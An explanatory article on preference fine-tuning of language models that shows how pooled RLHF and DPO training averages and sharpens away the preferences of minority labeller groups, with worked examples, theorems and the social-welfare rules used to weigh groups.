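# Selecting and weighting preference data so that a language model serves minority as well as majority preference groups

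## Preference fine-tuning and the points at which data is selected

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word of a text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions. In one part of post-training, called preference fine-tuning, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train the model on their choices. People often disagree about which answer is better, and their disagreements follow patterns, such as some people preferring brief answers while others want every caveat. So when developers decide whose choices to collect, which to discard and how much weight to give the rest, they also decide whose preferences the model will learn.

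Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he still updates.

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g |
| Preferred answer | "Golden swimmer, circling slow, / Gleaming scales in water's glow…" |
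| Rejected answer | "In circles bright, the goldfish glides, / A spark of sun…" |

This label needs no human judge, because a program can check the rule about the letter g. If the prompt had asked only for a poem, two readers could prefer different poems without either being mistaken. Lambert thinks the "Golden swimmer" poem is better even apart from the rule, but another reader could prefer the other one. Much of what people label is closer to this second case. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

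Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The standard record also has no field for who made the choice.

### From pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference data important. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then had contractors rank the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one people prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that score well.

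Turning choices into scores takes a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that people pick the answer with the higher reward more often as the gap grows:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

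The formula uses a single $r$ for everybody, so it does not distinguish a population in which everyone leans mildly towards $y_1$ from one in which 73% firmly want $y_1$ and 27% firmly want $y_2$. Either could produce a probability of 73%. A simple agreement rate does not separate these cases either. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which could reflect a good deal of carelessness or of real disagreement.

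The reward model is a neural network, written $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

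Here, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") answer, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. If the network scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the sum being averaged. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the rejected answer 2 points higher adds 2.13. Every pair has equal weight in the average.

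The language model then learns to earn reward, subject to a penalty for changing too much:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The prompts $x$ come from the dataset, and the answers $y$ come from the model itself. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi_\theta$ gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without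 the penalty, the language model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

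The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more sharply when $\beta$ is small. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

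$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}, \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ acts as the reward, so $\Delta_\theta$ is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Training raises the reward of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It has the most effect on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and almost none on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO therefore weights each pair by how wrong the model is about it, regardless of who supplied the label.

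Preference fine-tuning is less central than it was in 2023. Lambert now lists it as one of three main parts of post-training, between imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards instead of RLHF because every prompt in its training set had a definite correctness test. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept RLHF but put it last of eight stages because preference-based rewards are the easiest to game. The model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark still rose from 38.6% to 53.0% in that stage. They commissioned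 no new human labels, so the preferences behind that gain came from other people's data and models.

Mathematics and code have moved to training with checkable answers, which leaves preference fine-tuning with the open-ended requests. These often have no right answer for people to agree on, so the shift has probably concentrated the problem of disagreement in preference fine-tuning.

### Selection as a score and a rule

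Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, boil every selection method down to two parts. One is a score for each example, which they call its utility. The other is a rule that uses the scores to decide whether an example goes into the training set, and how many times. For preference pairs the whole range of such rules fits into one small change to the loss:

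$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \,\log\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$\Delta_i$ is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers of pair $i$, computed with either a reward model or the DPO formula, and $w_i$ is the pair's weight. A weight of 0 removes the pair, 1 keeps it, and 2 has the same effect on the loss as including it twice. Weights can also be fractional.

Two recent methods both select data by score, but their different scores lead to different selections. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares several cleaning methods, one of which scores each pair by the reward gap between its two answers and deletes the 10 to 40% of pairs with the smallest gap. This removes the preferences that are least plausible according to the reward model, including those where it scores the rejected answer higher. *STAGE* (2026), a method for training on several kinds of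 preference at once, uses an automatic scorer to mark which of 15 criteria are relevant to each prompt. It then samples 20,000 prompts so that common criteria do not crowd out rare ones, which a random sample would mostly miss.

Developers select preference data at four points, and InstructGPT illustrates most of them, though it was built mainly to be a more useful assistant. The first is the choice of whom to ask. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful answers. They acknowledged that the result reflected the stated preferences of those labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in general.

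The next step is choosing which comparisons to label. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and over 96% of the data was in English. A cap of 200 prompts per customer kept heavy users from dominating. This cap selects data according to who wrote the prompts rather than who judged the answers.

After the pairs are labeled, developers decide which ones to keep. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined the best-scoring parts of five public preference datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks. They also note that most leading developers do not disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders can study such filtering mainly on public data.

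The last decision is how much each pair, or each group's pairs, should count. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of comparisons, so a prompt with nine answers did not count six times as much as a prompt with four. They grouped the comparisons by prompt to save computation and stop the reward model from overfitting, not to treat people fairly. But weighting the loss can also serve fairness. OpenAI already wrote in its public announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that when a text affects a minority group more than other people, that group's preferences "should be weighted more heavily".

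In 2024 there was little systematic work to guide any of these choices. Albalak and colleagues called selection methods for preference fine-tuning "very nascent" and attributed their simplicity to underspecified goals, because researchers were still working out how best to collect preference data and for what purpose. They found three main approaches. The first, manual filtering, included hand selection, rules of thumb such as keeping Reddit comments with enough votes, and the private filtering that labelling companies do before delivery, which outsiders cannot reproduce. The second, model-based evaluation, used a language model to judge answers. GPT-4, for instance, filtered or ranked answers for the public datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. The third, reward-model reweighting, despite its name, typically means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model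 scores highest.

The field has grown since the survey, and a year later Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods. But how the surveyed approaches score data matters more here than their immaturity. They score an answer by its quality, popularity or predicted reward, and none scores a pair by whose preference it records. Scoring by vote count favours whatever most voters like.

### Preference groups and three meanings of robustness

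Success is harder to define for preference fine-tuning than for a single task, and people disagree about what it would consist of. Albalak and colleagues therefore suggested borrowing methods that make a model robust across preference groups.

A preference group is a set of people whose preferences over answers resemble each other's more than they resemble other people's. The members may share a nationality, a religion or an employer, or they may have no easily recorded trait in common. A minority group is a preference group that supplies a small share of the training pairs, whatever its share of the population. Even a majority of a model's users can be a minority group if the developers hired few labellers who share their preferences. Developers usually use pooled training, which combines everyone's pairs with equal weight and no record of who gave them. This favours whichever group supplied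 the most pairs.

Papers on preference data use the word "robust" in several senses. One is robustness to label noise, where labels do not reflect what the person prefers because of error or inattention. Yeh and Li count a label as wrong when the rejected answer is "genuinely preferable", which presumes that one of the two answers is better for everybody. Another is robustness to changed prompts, where a model keeps behaving well on requests unlike those in its preference data. InstructGPT had some of this robustness, since it could sometimes follow instructions in languages that its training data barely contained.

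From here on, the subject is robustness across groups, which means that the model serves each preference group acceptably, not just the average person. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) measures it by worst-group loss, the average loss of the group on which the model does worst. Robustness across groups can conflict with robustness to noise. A method that discounts labels that disagree with most others will discount a minority's sincere choices as well as mistakes. Protecting the worst-off group, in turn, may give extra weight to mistaken labels.

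Good performance on new labellers does not establish that a reward model serves minority preference groups. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five sets, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labellers used in training and only slightly lower, at 69.6%, on the held-out set. But all five sets came from one screened team, and nothing suggests that the split followed differences in their preferences.

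Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but most current work, such as *WildTrace* (2026), uses that abbreviation for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm whose "groups" are sets of answers to one prompt. The DPO-based version of their method has an unambiguous name, GR-DPO.

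## How pooled training loses minority preferences

Pooled training can erase a minority group's preferences even when all annotators label honestly and there is no limit on the number of labels. The reward model averages the groups' preferences, and the language model then learns to almost always give the response with the higher average. These two problems have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the other.

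### Averaging in the reward model

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the labels, and its members prefer A with probability $p_u$. The reward model never sees who gave a label, so it can only assign one probability, $q = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, to everybody. Its average loss on this pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_u \eta_u\big[p_u\log q + (1-p_u)\log(1-q)\big] = -\big[\bar p\log q + (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)\big], \qquad \bar p = \sum_u \eta_u p_u$$

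Because $q$ is the same for every group, the loss depends on the groups' preference probabilities only through their population-weighted average, $\bar p$. The slope of the loss is $-\bar p/q + (1-\bar p)/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = \bar p$, so the reward model minimizes its loss by predicting that average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the same result for all pairs together.

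The "population" here is the population of labels, not of users.

Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and 20% come from people who prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. The reward model would learn a gap of 2.20 from the majority's labels alone and −2.20 from the minority's alone. Pooling therefore understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's.

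### Sharpening in the language model

A reward gap of 1.05 still reflects some dissent. Little of it survives the next step. Putting the pooled reward into the formula for the best language model gives the odds that the model answers A rather than B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for both RLHF and DPO. They note that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's odds to between the 10th and 100th power. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that is neutral between the two answers, the example's odds of 2.85 to 1 become about 35,000 to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language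 Models with RLHF*, named the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

The result depends steeply on the minority's share of the labels. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Minority share of labels | Pooled probability of A | Reward gap | Odds of A over B after tuning ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 3,800,000 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 35,000 to 1 |
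| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 760 to 1 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Even at a 40% share, the minority would see its preferred answer only about 4% of the time.

The starting model matters too, because its odds multiply the result. Xiao and colleagues note that it can cause collapse even if the reward model is perfect and $\beta$ is 1. They sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is the cause, because a text's probability shrinks with every added word. I think this makes the finding less alarming if one long answer is improbable but many differently worded answers express the same view.

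The formula also describes the optimum, and real training often stops before reaching it. Some sharpening is useful too. If people disagree about a pair only through carelessness, always giving the more popular answer filters out mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their remedy works best at a moderate setting. They split the KL penalty into two terms, one that rewards varied answers and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the variety term at full strength, the model's odds match the population's, apart from the starting model's influence, but quality falls before the term reaches that strength. Xiao and colleagues also had to compromise. Their penalty is designed to match the reward model's probabilities exactly, but in its pure form it made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, so they relaxed it for answers to which the starting model assigns low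 probability.

Neither remedy undoes the averaging. Without sharpening, the model in the example would still answer A 74% of the time, even to people who want A only 10% of the time.

It is not unusual to be in the minority on some preference. If 20% of people were in the minority on each of formality, detail and communication style, independently, about half of all people would be in the minority on at least one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the harm from pooled training compounds for a user who differs from the majority on all three.

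### A lower bound on what a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the averaging argument into a theorem. They measure the difference between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair is the difference between their probabilities of choosing A. With two groups, the pooled probability differs from a group's own by exactly $1-\eta_u$ times this distance, where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the pooled data. In the example the distance is 0.8, so the error is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority.

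To get from probabilities to rewards, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights $\phi$. If $\phi^*$ are the weights that fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ those that fit group $u$ alone, then

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the reward mismatch. $D$ is an upper limit on the size of an answer's feature vector. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ lies from some comparison group than any other group does. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

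The second bound concerns the finished language model. The alignment gap is the difference between what group $u$ would get from a model tuned for it alone and what it gets from the pooled model, counting the group's own reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2}{D^2}$$

The published theorem has $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ without the squares, but its proof squares the reward mismatch and so supports the smaller bound above. $\lambda$ measures how independent the answers' features are. If any feature is redundant, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is uninformative. $L$ is the inverse of the lowest probability the model gives to any answer.

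A group's guaranteed loss grows as its share of the labels shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. A small $\beta$ pushes unpopular answers towards zero probability, which makes $L$ very large, so the guaranteed loss does not grow without limit as $\beta$ falls, even though it appears to. In the worked example, direct calculation shows that the minority loses about 2.2 points of reward, the whole difference between its preferred answer and the other one, while the majority loses less than 0.0001.

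The "minority" in the proof is the most distinctive group, whatever its size. A small group whose preferences fall between those of two larger groups may have no positive $\epsilon$, in which case the theorem does not establish that the group loses anything.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the theorem proves less than that name suggests. It shows that a pooled model falls short of a distinctive group's ideal, but any shared model must fall short for at least one group when the groups' ideals conflict. It does not establish whether the shortfall is large enough to matter. It also does not rule out a single model that serves the worst-off group much better, and their own remedy, which trains for that group, produces one. The argument would not apply to a model that could identify from the conversation which group it was serving.

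### Tests with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two kinds of user. One wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. They then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two users' preferences. The table shows how often the model predicted the preferred answer in new pairs.

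| Majority to minority users | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

From 2:1 onwards, the reward model scored below 0.5 for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop in the minority's score came with the first step away from equal numbers. The majority's score rose slightly at that step and not at all afterwards.

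The last column gives the two groups equal weight. If a developer instead tested on users in the same proportions as the training data, overall accuracy at 10:1 would be about 0.689, slightly higher than at 1:1, and the developer would not see the collapse in the minority's accuracy.

They also ran the whole pipeline on GPT-2, a small, early language model, using film reviews. In the preference data, 80% came from a majority that preferred positive reviews and 20% from a minority that preferred short ones. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

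This failure is odd because a short, positive review would have pleased both groups, and the max-min method did produce such reviews. Averaging alone should not have caused the failure. If the majority is indifferent to length and the minority always picks the shorter review, the pooled preference for the shorter of two equally positive reviews is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. Sharpening should have turned that into a strong preference for short reviews. The cause was probably something else, perhaps a link between length and sentiment in the reviews or a reward model too crude to learn the weaker signal.

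Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to isolate the averaging step. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise answers (20 to 35 words), a third detailed answers (60 to 90 words), and a third technical, formal answers (40 to 60 words). Each rater followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. The reward model was a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the texts, and they did not tune a language model.

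The proposed remedy, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), sorts raters into three clusters by the answers they chose, without using their true group labels, and trains a separate reward model for each cluster.

| Group | Pooled accuracy | PA-RLHF accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Minority" 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the groups were equal in size, so the "majority" was only the group the pooled model fit best, and being outnumbered cannot explain the other groups' low scores. The pooled model did worse than guessing overall, which suggests that a simple model failed to fit three conflicting tastes.

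The test set was also small. It contained a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points. The overall improvement of 21 points is too large to attribute to chance, but the narrowing of the gap could easily be chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence for separating conflicting preferences than for any claim about minorities.

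### Contested pairs that look settled

Real people disagree in more complicated ways than simulated groups with two or three programmed tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two human-labelled datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

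They then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common reason was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, vague prompts and matters of taste were also common. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. Most of this disagreement therefore looks like sincere preference, but the analysis does not show that the same people were outvoted each time, as a minority preference group would be.

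Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every annotator's label scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. Contested pairs should have had smaller reward gaps, since their pooled probability is closer to 0.5. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with majority-vote labels and once with all labels, and checked whether small reward gaps identified the contested pairs among 500 held-out ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. With all labels, the standard Bradley-Terry model scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

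This is probably because the derivation lets the reward model fit each pair separately, whereas a real reward model has to generalise to pairs it has never seen. If it learns that longer answers usually win, it will apply that rule just as confidently to pairs where people disagree about length. Training on all labels made the model less confident on all kinds of pairs, not only those where people disagreed. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, its average probability for the preferred answer was 0.67, compared with 0.79 when it was trained on majority-vote labels.

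The preference data did contain the missing information about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, the AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and as high as 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models can flag a divisive answer but not identify who dislikes it.

Replacing human labels with a language model's judgements does not help. With a standard judging prompt, the model picked a winner in 73.8% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

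### Borda count and hidden context

When a prompt has more than two answers, pooled training no longer follows the majority in any simple way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse labels that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers.

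Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, the reward $r(y)$ of each answer satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

where $y'$ is a randomly drawn competitor and $P$ is the pooled probability. The left side always rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

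Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In this example, a majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the failure helps the minority, because B is their favourite and the majority's second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, at the risk of blandness.

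Choices that look like routine data preparation can also decide whether a minority gets its preferred answer. One is which answers people compare. If the comparisons had left out C, which is no one's favourite, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Another is whether developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do. Answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A again comes first.

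Borda count cannot take into account how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts those who need the money. Suppose mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each high-income student and gives each low-income student 20. If 80% of the students are high-income, mentioning it adds 3.2 points per student on average, but pooled training still teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

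Pooling does not cause this harm when hidden context is only noise that affects every answer alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks answers by their average benefit. They also warn against deferring to whoever feels most strongly, since that could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Hidden context can come from the instructions given to annotators as well as from differences between the annotators themselves. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on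 the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. In the college example, recording each student's income would reveal that low-income students disagree with the rest, but not that the information benefits them by 20 points and leaves the others only 1 point worse off. This is because a label records only which answer a person preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

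## What counts as success when people disagree

A developer who wants a model to serve a minority group better has to decide what the model should do when people disagree and which people should judge the result. Researchers often leave one or the other unstated. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works on or near the subject and found that only 29 specified both a goal and a real population to measure it against.

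### Three goals for a model

Wu and Bodhwani use the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets to distinguish three goals for a model. Overton pluralism means setting out the range of views people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping current access. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.) Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective. If a user asks for an answer that puts people with limited mobility first, the model should keep to that priority. Distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three views, a model that answers the question many times should give the three answers in those proportions.

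A model can achieve one of these goals and fail at the others, so each needs its own test. For Overton pluralism, let $O_H$ be the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model presents. Two fractions then matter:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

A model could reach full coverage by listing every imaginable opinion, but its validity would then be low. Under steerable pluralism, a model succeeds if steering it toward a perspective brings its answers closer to those of real people who hold that perspective. A change in the answers is not enough, because a model asked to answer "as a farmer" may produce a caricature of one.

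A common measure for distributional pluralism is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model gives each answer and how often people choose it. It doesn't always capture what matters most to a minority. Suppose 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose answers A, B and C. A model that gives those answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time is at a distance of 0.1. So is a model that gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, even though it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

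Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in the population prefer it. Pooled preference fine-tuning is badly suited to this because it sharpens the model's output distribution and nearly eliminates less popular answers. Matching the population's shares is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful to the people asking the question. If 80% of people want answer A and 20% want B, a model that matches those shares gives the majority an answer they don't want 20% of the time, and the minority 80% of the time.

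### Whose preferences are the reference

The same answers can look perfect or terrible depending on which population they are compared with. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a model that predicts how often each group chooses option A.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model's prediction | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
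| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model gets both groups' preferences backwards, but the errors cancel exactly in the population total, so a developer who checked only that total would not notice them.

A reference population can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested Overton pluralism within a country or subgroup, so there is little evidence on whether models cover the range of views within a minority. If nobody chooses a reference population, the labellers become that population by default, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

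### Rules for weighing one group against another

None of the three goals determines what to do when the model can give only one answer and the groups want different ones. Deciding this requires a rule for weighing one group's benefit against another's, which economists call a social welfare function.

Let $V_u(\pi)$ be the average utility, or benefit, that group $u$ gets from model $\pi$. Let $\omega_u$ be the weight that the developer assigns to the group, with all the weights adding up to 1. The most common rules are the weighted average, the weighted product (also called Nash welfare) and the minimum, which gives the max-min objective:

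$$\sum_u \omega_u V_u(\pi), \qquad \prod_u V_u(\pi)^{\omega_u}, \qquad \min_u V_u(\pi)$$

All three belong to one family, which Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use with equal weights. With unequal weights it becomes

$$W_\rho(\pi) = \Big(\sum_u \omega_u V_u(\pi)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,\ \rho \ne 0$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the average. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the weighted product, and as $\rho$ falls towards $-\infty$, it approaches the utility of the worst-off group. A lower $\rho$ therefore puts more emphasis on groups with lower utility. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this family to decide whose preferences to spend a labelling budget on.

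The rules can lead to completely different choices. In this example, a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% could share any one of three models, with each group weighted by its share of the population.

| | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average | Weighted product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.760** | 0.666 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.680 | **0.679** | 0.60 |
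| Model 3 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.618 | 0.618 | **0.61** |

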